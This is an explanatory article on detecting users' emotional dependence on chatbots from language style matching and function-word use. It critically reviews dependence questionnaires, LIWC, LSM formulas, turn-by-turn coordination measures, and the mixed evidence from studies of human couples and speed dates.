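# Detecting Emotional Dependence on Chatbots from Language Style Matching and Pronoun Use

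## What is unhealthy dependence on a chatbot, and why look for it in writing style?

Emotional dependence on a chatbot is reliance on it for comfort that has become compulsive, exclusive or damaging to the user's autonomy or other relationships. It can form around a general assistant such as ChatGPT, or around a companion app such as Replika or Character.AI, which people use for friendship, romance and role play. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites recent US surveys in which 10% of adults used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. It is much less clear how many of these people are dependent, partly because dependence is hard to see from outside.

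Unhealthy dependence on a chatbot may show in a user's writing style. When two people talk, their rates of using small words such as "I", "the" and "but" tend to become more alike. Psychologists measure this similarity with a score from 0 to 1, called language style matching (LSM), and have used it as an index of rapport, the sense of being in tune with a conversation partner. A chatbot company could calculate the same score for a user and the assistant each week and treat a steady rise as a warning.

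The advantages of looking for dependence in writing style are mostly practical. The provider already holds the logs, so nobody has to fill in a questionnaire. Articles and pronouns are also hard to fake. Scientific American, reporting on the work of the psychologist James Pennebaker, notes that people who want to present themselves in a certain way choose their nouns and verbs to suit, but are unlikely to control their articles and pronouns. A program can also count these words without interpreting the messages, which seems less intrusive than using a content classifier, a model that labels what a message says (for instance, that the user calls the chatbot their only friend). A classifier can detect dependence only after the user writes something like that, whereas style might change earlier, before the user has mentioned the relationship or perhaps even noticed it.

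### Heavy use, rapport, attachment and dependence

Emotional dependence is different from heavy use, rapport and attachment. Heavy use shows that a tool is useful but reveals little about whether the user could stop. A programmer may keep an assistant open for eight hours a day and switch to a rival product tomorrow without minding. Rapport belongs to a single conversation, as when someone planning a holiday enjoys joking with the chatbot and then closes the window. Attachment lasts longer. A widower who tells a companion app about his day before going to bed would miss it if it went away. A student is emotionally dependent when she cannot calm down after an argument until the chatbot has answered, no longer rings her friends, and has tried more than once to cut down.

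In *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, a review of 51 peer-reviewed records, Yan (2026) also holds that frequent use, reliance or attachment should not count as dependence without impaired control or harm. Nguyen and colleagues define emotional overreliance by its qualities, such as whether it has become compulsive or crowds out other people, rather than by its intensity. When people use AI to make decisions, there is a fairly clear sign of overreliance, which is that the user accepted a wrong output. Emotional support can't be wrong in the same way, and a threshold based on intensity would require someone to decide how much support from an AI is too much.

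Attachment is the hardest of the three harmless conditions to tell from dependence. The HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions* summarises a 2026 paper by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, who argues that users of companion apps show all four markers of human attachment. They want to stay close to the companion, feel distress when they lose it, turn to it for comfort under stress, and draw enough security from it to get on with the rest of life. In one study, Replika users rated their relationship with their companion as closer than any human relationship except one with a family member. The fourth marker is a benefit, however, and De Freitas distinguishes secure from dysfunctional attachment. Yan reports an observational study of long-term companion users in which attachment was associated with lower loneliness and better well-being, although such a design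 cannot show which came first. Attachment anxiety, by contrast, is a lasting personal tendency to fear abandonment and seek reassurance, which people already have when they start using the chatbot.

Distress at losing access to a chatbot can reflect either ordinary attachment or unhealthy dependence. Nguyen and colleagues recount that when the companion app Soulmate shut down, users described the loss of a relationship, and some reported grief, anxiety and sleep problems. Attachment theory predicts grief after the loss of any close bond, so grief alone does not show that these users had relied on the app compulsively. Yet the standard questionnaires treat distress at losing access as a symptom of dependence.

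### How researchers measure dependence

Questionnaires for unhealthy dependence on chatbots have no agreed definition to build on. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) notes this lack of consensus and adds that some critics doubt the construct because they see too little evidence of real impairment. Researchers have still developed instruments to measure dependence, and *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* counts at least seven, each supported by only a few studies.

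One of the most direct measures comes from *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI that asked 981 adults to talk with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. To measure emotional dependence, the researchers took the "craving" subscale of the Affective Dependence Scale, which concerns dependence on other people, and replaced the person with a chatbot. Participants rated five statements from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree), and the score is the average. Two of the statements are "Honestly, I always need the chatbot to be available" and "I think I am emotionally dependent on the chatbot". A third begins "When the chatbot distances itself from me", which fits a partner better than a program that answers whenever the user types.

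After the first week, the average score was 1.45 (SD 0.73), so most participants were near the bottom of the scale. This is partly because 71.5% of them had never used a companion chatbot, but the wording probably contributes too, since one statement includes the phrase "unbearable emptiness". A scale like this can identify a few extreme cases, but it is poorly suited to detecting the change from no dependence to some, which an early warning would have to catch. *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence* describes a similar rewording for adolescents, in which researchers softened the romantic items and five experts approved the result. The experts' approval supports the wording but doesn't show whether high scorers are worse off.

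The trial also used the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, whose 11 items follow the diagnostic criteria for internet gaming disorder. Several describe plain impairment, such as lost sleep or failed attempts to cut down. Another is about turning to the chatbot to relieve helplessness or anxiety, and the widower might well answer yes to it. The scale also overlaps with measures of dependence. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) reports dropping two items, on irritability without access and on failed attempts to use the tool less, because a separate dependence questionnaire in the same survey already covered them. When researchers keep such items, part of any correlation between "problematic use" and "dependence" comes from the overlap in questions.

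Yankouskaya, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-D12*, took a different approach because they doubted that addiction criteria suit chatbots. They tested 26 statements on 526 people in the UK and kept 12, each rated from 1 to 6. Six form an instrumental subscale about tasks and decisions ("Making decisions without it feels somewhat uneasy"). The other six form a relationship subscale, with statements such as "I interact with it as if it were a genuine companion". Answers within each subscale were closely related. Cronbach's alpha, which measures this consistency and has a maximum of 1, was 0.84 for the instrumental subscale and 0.91 for the relationship subscale.

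The relationship subscale is consistent, but it does not measure harm, since none of its statements concern lost control or damage to the user's life. Yankouskaya and colleagues say that dependency, as they use the term, need not mean dysfunction. The two most heavily weighted statements both begin with the chatbot helping the user "feel less alone", so the subscale depends heavily on relief from loneliness. Early checks removed seven items, all reverse-worded, including one about keeping to the intended amount of time. For 11 of the 12 remaining statements, agreement counts as dependence, so a respondent who tends to agree with everything will also look dependent. A Turkish validation, *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model* (2026), has since marked one relationship item as a candidate for removal.

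Similar problems are common in the field. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, reviewed 37 empirical studies and compared how each defined the problem with what its questionnaire items covered. Six studies defined it at least partly as psychological or emotional dependence. Only one of these used items that fit that definition. Four used items that measured compulsive use, and the sixth used items that were mixed or impossible to classify. Another of the 37 studies took seven items from a scale for fast-food addiction.

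Building a detector raises two further problems. The first is that a detector needs a yes-or-no answer, which questionnaires do not necessarily supply. *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students* reports that the eight-item AI Chatbot Dependence Scale has no clinical cut-off, so researchers who use it treat the score as a matter of degree. The second is that questionnaires rely on self-report, which, as Fang and colleagues point out, assumes accurate and truthful answers. People who hide their chatbot use from family or therapists (an item on the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale) may hide it from a survey too. That is a good reason to look at logs, but the only widely available standard for checking a log-based score is the questionnaire.

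### Function words and LIWC

Function words are short words that carry grammar more than topic: pronouns, articles, prepositions, conjunctions, auxiliary verbs and negations. The Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy describes them as very common in speech and hard to notice consciously. In the sentence "I called my sister but she was not at the house", eight of the 11 words are function words, and only "called", "sister" and "house" carry the topic. Replacing those three with "emailed", "landlord" and "office" changes the subject but leaves the function words the same.

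The usual tool for counting them is Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a dictionary program that Pennebaker and colleagues developed. According to Chung and Pennebaker, groups of judges rated how closely some 2,000 words and word stems belonged to each of several dozen categories, including pronouns, articles and prepositions. The program looks up every word of a text and reports the percentage in each category. For the sentence about the sister, it would report 27% personal pronouns (three of 11 words) and 9% articles. Percentages vary widely from one sentence to the next, so an analyst needs a good deal of text from each speaker.

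Tausczik and Pennebaker (2010), in *The Psychological Meaning of Words*, present these counts as a way to link everyday word use to real-world behaviour, and much of the program's popularity rests on that promise. Hunter and Grant, in *Is LIWC reliable, efficient and effective*, write that the software is meant to analyse form and function at once and so give insight into the psychology behind the words. But according to LIWC's own guide, a pronoun score is simply the percentage of words that are pronouns, and its psychological meaning is less clear.

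The argument that these words are hard to fake is also limited, because it is about people. A match depends on the chatbot's words as well as the user's, and a model generates each of the chatbot's replies from the user's earlier messages, under instructions that the company can change.

### Why speakers converge

Convergence happens when one speaker's language becomes more like their partner's. *Who Accommodates Whom?* (Chen, Guan and Jeong, 2026) describes two explanations of what drives it.

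Communication accommodation theory treats style matching as social. Speakers adjust their language towards a partner's to win approval or closeness, and away from it to mark distance, as they may with members of a group they regard as foreign. On this account, a user who drifts towards the chatbot's style is behaving like someone who wants to be on good terms with it.

The interactive alignment model does not assume any such wish. Hearing or reading a word makes it easier to produce next, which psychologists call priming, and the same goes for sentence patterns and meanings. Two speakers who keep priming each other end up talking alike, largely without awareness. Chen and colleagues stress that a chatbot's text can therefore prime a reader as well as a person's can, even though the chatbot has no social motives of its own.

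Convergence is a sign of a bond only if it comes from accommodation. If it comes from priming, the people who read the most chatbot prose should converge most, and a programmer who has the assistant open all day is more likely to converge than a widower. The score would then be an indirect measure of heavy use, which the provider can measure directly from its usage records.

Even accommodation does not always mean closeness, since the theory also covers adjustments people make to be understood. Chen and colleagues cite earlier research in which people matched the sentence structures of computers more than those of other people, apparently because they thought the computer had a limited ability to understand them. Today's fluent models should give users less reason to do this, although old habits may persist. A person who matches a chatbot's style may therefore want its company, or may just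 want a usable answer.

### The chain of inference

To get from word counts to a warning about someone's welfare, the proposal needs five links to hold in a row.

| Link | What must hold | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Text score to adaptation | The user's writing has moved towards the chatbot's | The chatbot moved towards the user, or the two were alike from the start |
| Adaptation to rapport | The user adapts out of a sense of being in tune | Priming, or a wish to be understood |
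| Rapport to attachment | Good conversations grow into a lasting tie | The user enjoys the exchange and leaves |
| Attachment to dependence | The tie becomes compulsive or exclusive | The attachment is secure |
| Dependence to harm | The user's life gets worse | The user relies heavily on the chatbot without visible damage |

A longer chain weakens the correlation between the text score and harm. Suppose that each stage influences only the next and that all the relations are linear. The correlation between the two ends is then the product of the correlations along the way. With five links of 0.7 each, which would be strong by the standards of psychology, the text score would correlate with harm at 0.7⁵, or about 0.17. With five links of 0.5, the correlation falls to 0.03. These numbers are illustrative, but they show how a score could measure rapport fairly well and still be almost useless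 for predicting harm.

The real relations are probably less orderly. Hours of use might raise both priming and dependence, so the score could predict dependence even without a bond. Dependence might also arise without much rapport. In the 2025 trial, heavy users assigned non-personal topics showed more dependence than those free to choose their subject. A measure based on rapport could miss such people.

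A provider might reply that it doesn't need the chain, as long as the score predicts who will later report dependence. This is a fair position, and common in machine learning, but it means the detector learns to detect whatever the questionnaire measures. A detector tuned to reproduce the relationship scores of LLM-D12, for example, would learn to find people who treat the chatbot as company, and would readily flag the contented widower.

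## How is language style matching calculated?

Gonzales, Hancock and Pennebaker introduced the LSM algorithm in 2010 to study small groups, and psychologists now mostly use a version for two speakers. An analyst pools everything each speaker wrote in a conversation and runs LIWC on the two texts to get percentages for nine categories of function word: personal pronouns, impersonal pronouns ("it", "that"), articles, conjunctions, prepositions, auxiliary verbs, common adverbs ("very", "just"), negations and quantifiers ("few", "lots"). The score for each category is

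1 − |a − b| / (a + b + 0.0001)

where a and b are the two speakers' percentages and |a − b| is the size of the difference between them. LSM is the average of the category scores. Here is the calculation for a user and an assistant, with three categories instead of nine:

| Category | User | Assistant | Difference | Sum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | 12% | 8% | 4 | 20 | 0.80 |
| Articles | 4% | 7% | 3 | 11 | 0.73 |
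| Negations | 3% | 1% | 2 | 4 | 0.50 |

The average is 0.68. Negations have the lowest score, even though their rates differ by only two percentage points, because the formula divides the difference by the sum. *Introducing rLSM* (Müller-Frommeyer, Frommeyer and Kauffeld, 2018) explains that this is desirable because a gap of two points means more in a category that makes up 4% of a conversation than in one that makes up 20%. It also cites benchmarks of 0.60 for low matching and 0.85 for high, so 0.68 would be on the low side.

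LIWC's *Understanding and Using LSM* explains that the 0.0001 prevents division by zero when neither speaker uses a category. The formula then gives that category a score of 1, a perfect match, even though there were no words to compare, so analysts should leave it out of the average.

### What LSM cannot show

LSM is symmetric. In the example, the pronoun score rises from 0.80 to 1.00 if the user goes from 12% pronouns to 8%, or if the assistant goes from 8% to 12%. A provider that sees the weekly score rise therefore can't tell whether the user is picking up the assistant's style or the assistant is imitating the user. By default, LIWC pools all of a speaker's text within a conversation, so the order of the messages doesn't affect the score either.

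Two strangers who have never communicated can also score high, because English grammar limits how far people's rates can differ. One person's letter to a landlord and another's holiday diary will both contain many articles and prepositions. The problem also affects research on human couples. *Three explanations for the link between language style matching and liking*, a dissertation on that research, points out that matching may reflect a similarity that existed before the conversation, whereas earlier work had assumed that the speakers converged during it.

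Litterer, Jurgens and Card (2025), in *Coordinating Chaos*, reviewed 25 measures of this kind and grouped them by what they capture. Most capture how similar two speakers' language is over a whole conversation, as LSM does. Some capture turn-by-turn coordination, which is how much more likely a speaker is to use a word category right after the partner has used it. Only three capture convergence during a conversation. This shortage is a problem for detecting growing dependence, because the provider needs to know whether a user is changing.

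### Scoring each message separately

Reciprocal LSM, proposed by Müller-Frommeyer and colleagues, accounts for the order of the messages, which ordinary LSM ignores. It applies the same formula to each message and the one it answers. In one of their simulated exchanges, function words make up 60%, 30% and 10% of speaker A's three messages, and 10%, 30% and 60% of speaker B's replies. Both speakers average 33%, so ordinary LSM is 1.00, the maximum. Under reciprocal LSM, B's replies score 0.29, 1.00 and 0.29, an average of 0.52. A's second and third messages each score 0.50 against the reply before them. The average of the two speakers' scores is 0.51. Because each speaker is scored separately, an analyst could look at the user's score alone.

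If the assistant's message contains no prepositions, the analyst discards that pair of messages because the user had none to match. If the assistant used prepositions and the user used none, the pair scores 0.

Müller-Frommeyer and colleagues calculated both scores for 77 recorded conversations in German between people who had just met. The median was 0.82 for ordinary LSM and 0.17 for the reciprocal version, and they concluded that the ordinary score overestimates matching. It probably does, but much of the difference could come from the length of the texts. Statements averaged fewer than 12 words (about 145,000 words in more than 12,500 statements), and the formula works badly on texts that short.

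Short messages can make two people's styles look less similar than they are. In a ten-word message, each pronoun is 10% of the text, so the pronoun rate can only change in steps of 10 percentage points. Suppose two people match perfectly in the long run, both using pronouns for 10% of their words. If one sends a ten-word message with one pronoun and the other sends a ten-word reply with two, their pronoun score is 0.67, and if the reply has none, the score is 0. Chance can only lower the score of a perfectly matched pair, since the maximum is 1. Litterer and colleagues describe a test by Arnet and colleagues on random pairs of texts of equal length, in which LSM rose by more than 0.15 when the length increased from 21 words to 320.

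A chatbot user could set off a false alarm just by writing more. A widower who begins with one-line messages to a companion app and later writes whole paragraphs about his day will get a higher message-by-message score even if his style has not changed. Longer messages may well be a sign that he is growing attached to the app, but the provider could detect that sign by counting his words.

The choice between LSM and the reciprocal version also affects who gets flagged, because conversations with high LSM were hardly more likely than others to have a high reciprocal score. Across the 77 conversations, the rank correlation between the two overall scores was 0.09, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

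### Measuring who reacts to whom

Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee (2011), in *Chameleons in imagined conversations*, used a measure that does have a direction. For a user and an assistant, and a word category t, it is

P(user's reply contains t, given that the assistant's message did) − P(user's reply contains t)

The two speakers need not use the same word, since "never" and "can't" both count as negations. Suppose a user sends 100 replies, 40 of which follow an assistant message with a negation. If 18 of those 40 replies and 30 of all 100 contain a negation, the score is 18/40 − 30/100 = 0.15. A score of 0 would mean that the assistant's negations make no difference, and a negative score would mean that the user uses negations less often after the assistant has used one. Swapping the roles gives a separate score for the assistant.

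Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee preferred this measure to a correlation, which treats the presence and absence of a word category alike. Someone who answers "What?" with a sentence containing an article has not failed to adapt, but the mismatch would lower the correlation.

The researchers also had to rule out topic as the explanation, since two people discussing what they don't like will both use negations. They therefore compared each message with the partner's second reply instead of the first. The topic was probably still the same, but the score fell in every category, sometimes dramatically, so the matching also depended on something about the immediately preceding message.

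They found coordination in all nine categories across 220,579 exchanges between film characters. The characters have no real feelings towards each other, and the screenwriters who wrote both sides were not trying to win anyone's approval in the conversation. People evidently write dialogue this way out of habit. A positive score is therefore poor evidence of a bond, especially on a companion app where the user and the chatbot are acting out a story.

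The measure is also noisy for a single person. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee dropped pairs of characters when any relevant count was below 10, a minimum that is enough for averaging over thousands of pairs but not for judging one user. In the example with 100 replies, the 95% confidence interval around 0.15 runs from about 0.04 to 0.26. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) applied the same measure to English chat logs and found a user average of only 0.035. With the example's sampling error, distinguishing such a score from zero in a single category would take about 1,000 replies.

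### Long replies and rare words

Chatbots create a further difficulty because they write so much. In the example, 12 of the 60 replies that did not follow an assistant negation contain one, a proportion of 0.20. The proportion of user replies with a negation is therefore 0.25 higher when the assistant has just used one (0.45 − 0.20). The score is only 0.15 because it compares the 40 replies that followed an assistant negation with all 100 replies, including those 40. It equals the difference of 0.25 multiplied by 0.60, the share of assistant messages without a negation.

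The score therefore shrinks as the assistant's messages get longer. In Chen and colleagues' sample of GPT-4o conversations, the median assistant message had 271 tokens, or roughly that many words. If 1% of words are negations, about 93% of messages that long contain at least one. The same gap of 0.25 would then produce a score of about 0.02. Almost every message of that length contains an article and a preposition, so the score for those categories will be close to zero whatever the user writes.

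Message length can also inflate the score. When long messages draw long replies, both are more likely to contain words from any given category, so the measure registers coordination even if the speakers are only matching each other's length. Litterer and colleagues describe an influential finding that linked coordination to social status. When other researchers controlled for message length, the coordination fell sharply and its relationship with status disappeared.

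Litterer and colleagues recommend two alternatives. The first, a regression by Xu and colleagues, predicts whether a reply contains a category from whether the previous message did, holding length constant. The second, the hierarchical alignment model by Doyle and colleagues, corrects for a category's baseline frequency and uses odds instead of raw probabilities. A rise from 20% to 45% multiplies the odds by about 3.3, and so does a rise from 1% to 3.2% in a rare category, although the second rise is less than a tenth as large in percentage points. In simulations, the hierarchical model recovered the true amount of coordination for both rare and common words, but neither LSM nor the subtraction measure did.

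The hierarchical model also estimates each speaker's tendency together with the group's, so a user with few messages gets an estimate close to the group average. This prevents a handful of odd replies from triggering an alarm, but it also makes a user who really is unusual look ordinary until they have written many messages.

### Comparing users with a random partner

Turn-by-turn coordination compares a user's replies with the same user's normal habits. Chen and colleagues instead compared two similarity scores, which they calculated for every user message after the first. The "within" score is the message's similarity to the assistant message just before it, and the "between" score is its similarity to an assistant message picked at random from a different conversation.

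A random partner works as a control because the user can't have adapted to it. Any resemblance must come from something else, such as English grammar or the habits that GPT-4o shows with everyone. This is the baseline similarity, and only the excess over it can count as adaptation within the conversation. Chen and colleagues put both kinds of score into one model:

S = β₀ + β₁·Within + β₂·Turn + β₃·(Within × Turn) + u + ε

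S is the similarity score, and Within is 1 for the user's real partner and 0 for the random one. Turn is the position in the conversation, measured from the average position. The term u allows some conversations to have higher similarity throughout, and ε is the remaining noise. The four coefficients have the following meanings:

- β₀ is the baseline similarity at the average turn.
- β₁ is how much more the user resembles the real partner than the random one at that point.
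- β₂ is how much the baseline changes with each turn. If it is near zero, the users are not becoming more like assistants in general.
- β₃ is how much the gap between the real and the random partner widens with each turn, which is convergence.

Suppose β₀ is 0.50, β₁ is 0.04, β₂ is 0 and β₃ is 0.005. At the average turn, a user's message scores 0.50 against a random assistant message and 0.54 against the real one. Four turns later, the score against a random message is still 0.50, but the score against the real one has risen to 0.56.

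Even a large β₁ does not show that the user adapted. The assistant may have shifted its style towards the user's first, in which case the user's next message would resemble the assistant's even if the user's style hadn't changed. Chen and colleagues therefore ran the same model in the other direction, comparing each assistant message with the user message before it. If β₃ is positive for the user and near zero for the assistant, changes in the assistant's style can't easily explain the growing similarity.

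Chen and colleagues did not match random partners by topic, so β₁ also includes any effect of a conversation's subject on both sides' grammar. They also drew only one random partner for each message, and the result depended somewhat on the draw. Two implementations of the analysis, with different draws, gave p-values of 0.056 and 0.003 for the users' β₃. The result held for the sample as a whole in ten further draws, with β₃ positive and significant every time and between 0.0028 and 0.0047. For an individual user, averaging over many random partners would be safer.

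Comparisons with random partners can also show how little of a score is due to the conversation. In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) calculated LSM message by message for human dialogues and compared the real replies with random ones. The real replies matched significantly better in eight of the nine categories in radio interviews, five in dialogues written for English learners, and only one in film scripts. The scripts came from the same collection in which Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee had found coordination in all nine categories. The 2025 study used far fewer conversations and a measure that is less reliable on short messages, so it could easily have missed a small effect.

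In *Finding Zelig in Text*, Jones, Cotterill and colleagues (2014) proposed using the person's other communications as the baseline instead. People vary their language by different amounts anyway, and this baseline shows how much of the variation is specific to one partner. But a chatbot company usually has only what the user wrote to the chatbot, and asking for emails as well would remove much of the supposed advantage of counting small words. The company could instead use the first few weeks of chats as the baseline, if the user had not already begun to adapt by then.

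### How steady coordination can go with growing similarity

A user can become more like the assistant while turn-by-turn coordination stays the same. In the example above, the assistant used negations in 40 of 100 messages. The user did so in 30% of replies overall and in 45% of replies that followed an assistant negation. Suppose the user's figures rise to 40% and 55% six months later. The coordination score is still 0.15, but the user now uses negations as often as the assistant.

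This is why two findings on the same collection of chats are compatible. Chen and colleagues report growing similarity in users' pronouns, whereas Blevins found no consistent trend in coordination over a conversation. Blevins notes that speakers who coordinate at a steady rate can still converge cumulatively, much as a car moving at a constant speed keeps getting closer to its destination.

The analogy holds only if each small adjustment lasts, because otherwise the similarity doesn't build up. Someone might echo the assistant's negations in every conversation and return to their old habits afterwards. Their coordination would be positive for years without any lasting change in style.

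### Problems with real chat logs

Much of what a user sends to a chatbot is not the user's own writing. In Chen and colleagues' sample, the mean user message had 324 tokens but the median had only 18, mainly because a few users pasted in very long texts. If someone types "is this rude?" above a 300-word email from their landlord, the score will reflect the landlord's style. Pasting back a draft that the assistant wrote earlier is worse, because the score then compares the assistant's writing with itself. Code also distorts the score, because words like "if", "not", "and" and "for" are commands in many programming languages. Before counting, an analyst should remove code, quotations and any long passage that repeats an earlier assistant message.

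Role-play is harder to remove because the user did write it. A user who narrates a story in the third person will use "she" and "he" far more than usual, and so will a chatbot that continues the story. Their styles match because they are writing in the same genre. Deleting these messages would solve the problem, but on a companion app it might also remove most of the evidence about the relationship.

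Not all of the categories apply to other languages. Blevins notes that the Russian, Turkish and Chinese versions of LIWC have no category for articles. If the software records 0% for both speakers and the analyst leaves articles in, they get the maximum score of 1. If the other eight categories average 0.68, this raises the LSM to 0.72. Even if the analyst removes articles, a Turkish score based on eight categories is not directly comparable with an English one based on nine.

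Voice conversations require extra decisions about how to transcribe speech. Müller-Frommeyer and colleagues had transcribers divide overlapping speech into artificial turns and follow fixed rules for sounds such as "hmm". A turn that consists only of "uh-huh" may contain no function words. Chen and colleagues found baselines of about 0.55 in typed chats with GPT-4o and 0.24 in telephone calls between people, though the calls also differed in other ways, including much shorter turns. Still, a user who switches from typing to voice could show a large change in similarity without any change in their relationship with the chatbot.

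Scores from different formulas are not interchangeable either. Chen and colleagues calculated S with cosine similarity rather than LSM, comparing the overall pattern of rates across ten categories. For the three categories in the table at the start, the cosine similarity is 0.91 and the LSM is 0.68, so a provider could not apply a threshold based on one measure to scores from the other.

### Which measure suits monitoring

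A provider that wants an early warning should use the comparison with random partners, applied week by week instead of turn by turn. Ordinary LSM is easier to calculate, but it would rise just as readily if the assistant adopted the user's style as if the user adopted the assistant's. Turn-by-turn coordination shows who is adapting to whom and would be a useful second check with a control for length, but it could stay the same even if the user's style changed a great deal.

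The comparison would need some changes before it could monitor individuals. The β₃ of Chen and colleagues is an average over the whole sample, so the provider would have to estimate a separate slope for each user. The random partners should be replies to other people from the same version of the assistant in the same week, on similar topics. Then, if an update makes the assistant use fewer pronouns, the real and random partners will change together. The provider should also run the analysis in the other direction, in case the assistant is adapting its style to the user's.

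The provider could avoid the bias from short messages by joining a user's messages into blocks of equal length, which LIWC can do automatically, and cutting the assistant's text to the same size. Blocks of 500 words would be reasonable. At the median of 18 words per message, a user fills one block with about 28 messages. Someone who sends ten messages a day would fill a block in three days, but someone who sends two a week would need 14 weeks, which is too slow for an early warning.

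## What does style matching predict between people?

Early results did not support psychologists' expectation that style matching reflects how much two people like each other. In *Linguistic Style Matching in Social Interaction*, Niederhoffer and Pennebaker (2002) ran two experiments, with 130 and 32 participants, in which pairs of students talked in private internet chat rooms. They then analysed President Richard Nixon's conversations with three aides on the Watergate tapes. Speakers matched each other both over whole conversations and from one turn to the next, but matching was unrelated to the quality of the conversation as rated by either the participants or outside judges.

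Krakovsky (2013), in *Choose Your Words Wisely to Win a Negotiation*, recounts that Pennebaker heard a couple breaking up in a radio play and noticed that their language was almost identical. On the Watergate tapes, too, the speakers matched about as much in hostile conversations as in friendly ones. Pennebaker concluded that matching reflects engagement, or how closely two people attend to each other's thoughts and feelings, whether or not they enjoy the conversation. He and Niederhoffer called this the coordination-engagement hypothesis and preferred it to the idea that matching shows rapport.

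The failure to find a link with quality might be partly due to the measure. Müller-Frommeyer and colleagues point out that researchers use the name LSM for at least three different metrics, and the 2002 experiments came before the formula that is now standard. But later studies with the standard formula have also had difficulty finding the link.

### Groups, speed dates and couples

*Language Style Matching as a Predictor of Social Dynamics in Small Groups* (Gonzales, Hancock and Pennebaker, 2010), which introduced the standard LSM formula, did find a link with liking. The researchers put 324 students into groups of four to six strangers. Of these groups, 41 met face to face and 34 met in an online chat. They spent ten minutes getting acquainted and then searched almanacs for the answers to 22 questions. Afterwards the students rated their group, and the researchers measured its cohesiveness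 by averaging the answers to eight questions about liking. Groups whose LSM was one standard deviation higher were 0.28 standard deviations more cohesive (p = 0.04), and whether they met in person or online made no significant difference.

The effect is modest, and LSM varied little, with a mean of 0.88 and a standard deviation of 0.03. The number of words a group produced predicted cohesiveness much better, with a coefficient of 0.70. The LSM model did not control for word count, and longer texts tend to have higher LSM, so some of the 0.28 effect could reflect that groups whose members like each other talk more.

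Matching also predicted how many answers the face-to-face groups got right (0.58). Among the online groups, whose typed conversations are closer to chatbot use, the coefficient was −0.18 and not significant. *Temporal Patterns of Cohesiveness in Virtual Groups* still later used LSM to measure cohesiveness in online groups. This treats a modest correlate of liking as if it were liking itself, and a provider that reads a rising score as growing attachment would be doing the same.

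The best-known results concern romance. Psychologists transcribed 40 four-minute speed dates at Northwestern University and calculated LSM for each. Within a day, the daters reported whether they wanted to see each other again. The odds that both said yes roughly tripled with each standard deviation increase in LSM (odds ratio 3.05, p = 0.039). Both said yes after 33% of the dates with above-median LSM and 9% of the others. With 40 dates, those percentages must be six of 18 and two of 22, so the finding rests on eight mutual matches. The researchers had also chosen the 40 dates to cover a wide range of interaction quality, which can make an association look stronger than in an ordinary sample.

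The same team collected ten days of instant messages from 86 dating couples, who were about 19 years old on average, and asked three months later whether they were still together. Of the 43 couples with above-median LSM, 33 (77%) were still together, compared with 23 of the other 43 (53%). Each standard deviation increase in LSM was associated with 1.95 times the odds of staying together (p = 0.012).

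A difference of this size is interesting for a theory of relationships but not much use for judging a particular couple. Predicting that high scorers would stay together and low scorers would split up would have been correct for 53 of the 86 couples, compared with 56 if one ignored LSM and predicted that every couple would last.

Matching was also not significantly correlated with how satisfied the couples were (r = 0.11, p = 0.32). The researchers took this to mean that LSM captures something about a relationship that people don't report. They may be right, but this result doesn't show what LSM captures.

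Some evidence suggests that matching changes within a relationship. The University of Texas at Austin's *What Mimicking One's Language Style May Mean About the Relationship* (2010) summarises work by Pennebaker and the psychologist Molly Ireland, who studied the writing of famous couples, such as the poets Elizabeth Barrett and Robert Browning, and found that couples match more in happier periods. In the same article, Pennebaker remarks that people who have just read a book or watched a film find themselves talking like the author or the characters. If so, matching doesn't require a bond or even a partner who responds.

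### What happened when other labs tried

In the largest test of LSM in couples, relationship researchers first found that LSM predicted commitment among 41 couples with young children, which might have explained why matching couples stay together. They then obtained transcripts from four other labs and preregistered their hypotheses for the last three samples. The table gives the standardised coefficients for LSM, with more than one where the researchers used several measures.

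| Couples | Commitment | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| 41 with young children | 0.33, 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 79 dating, recruited at a university | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| 99 adolescent | 0.05, 0.00, 0.00 | 0.18, 0.18 |
| 95 married | −0.15, −0.17 | −0.08, −0.03 |
| 69 expecting a first child | −0.04 | 0.06 |

The correlation of 0.33 that prompted the project was never replicated, and among the married couples the correlation was negative. Across all 383 couples, LSM correlated with commitment at 0.05 (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.15) and with satisfaction at 0.10 (−0.002 to 0.20). A correlation of 0.10 is very small. If both scores follow a normal distribution, about 53% of couples in the top half for matching would also be in the top half for satisfaction, compared with 47% of the rest. Researchers would need about 780 couples to have a good chance of detecting a correlation of this size.

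The conditions were not ideal for finding an effect. The couples talked on camera in a laboratory, whereas the break-up study used private messages. Most of them reported high commitment, and in four of the five samples LSM had a mean of at least 0.85 and a standard deviation of 0.05 or less. With so little variation in commitment or LSM, a real association could be hard to see, although a large one would probably still have shown up.

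Two of the samples are more relevant to monitoring because the researchers followed the couples over time. LSM did not reliably predict changes in commitment or satisfaction over the next two months among the dating couples, or over about nine months among the expectant ones. In the expectant couples, commitment and satisfaction did not predict changes in LSM either. This evidence is weak because only 42 couples returned for the second visit, but it still matters because a dependence detector would rely on changes over time, while most research on LSM compares different pairs at a single point.

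None of the five samples was used to test whether couples with matching language styles stay together, so that finding still depends on the original 86 couples. The researchers who pooled the data recommended replicating the finding before trying to explain it.

The evidence on first impressions is a little better. Ireland's dissertation, *Three explanations for the link between language style matching and liking*, separated convergence during a conversation from similarity that existed beforehand. In four-minute conversations between men and women, both sexes were more interested in partners with whom their style had converged. In eight-minute online chats, only the men were. *Does It Matter What I Say?*, a study of how people react to being ostracised, also cites a meta-analysis in which accommodation was consistently associated with positive evaluations, but that analysis includes ways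 of adapting that don't involve function words.

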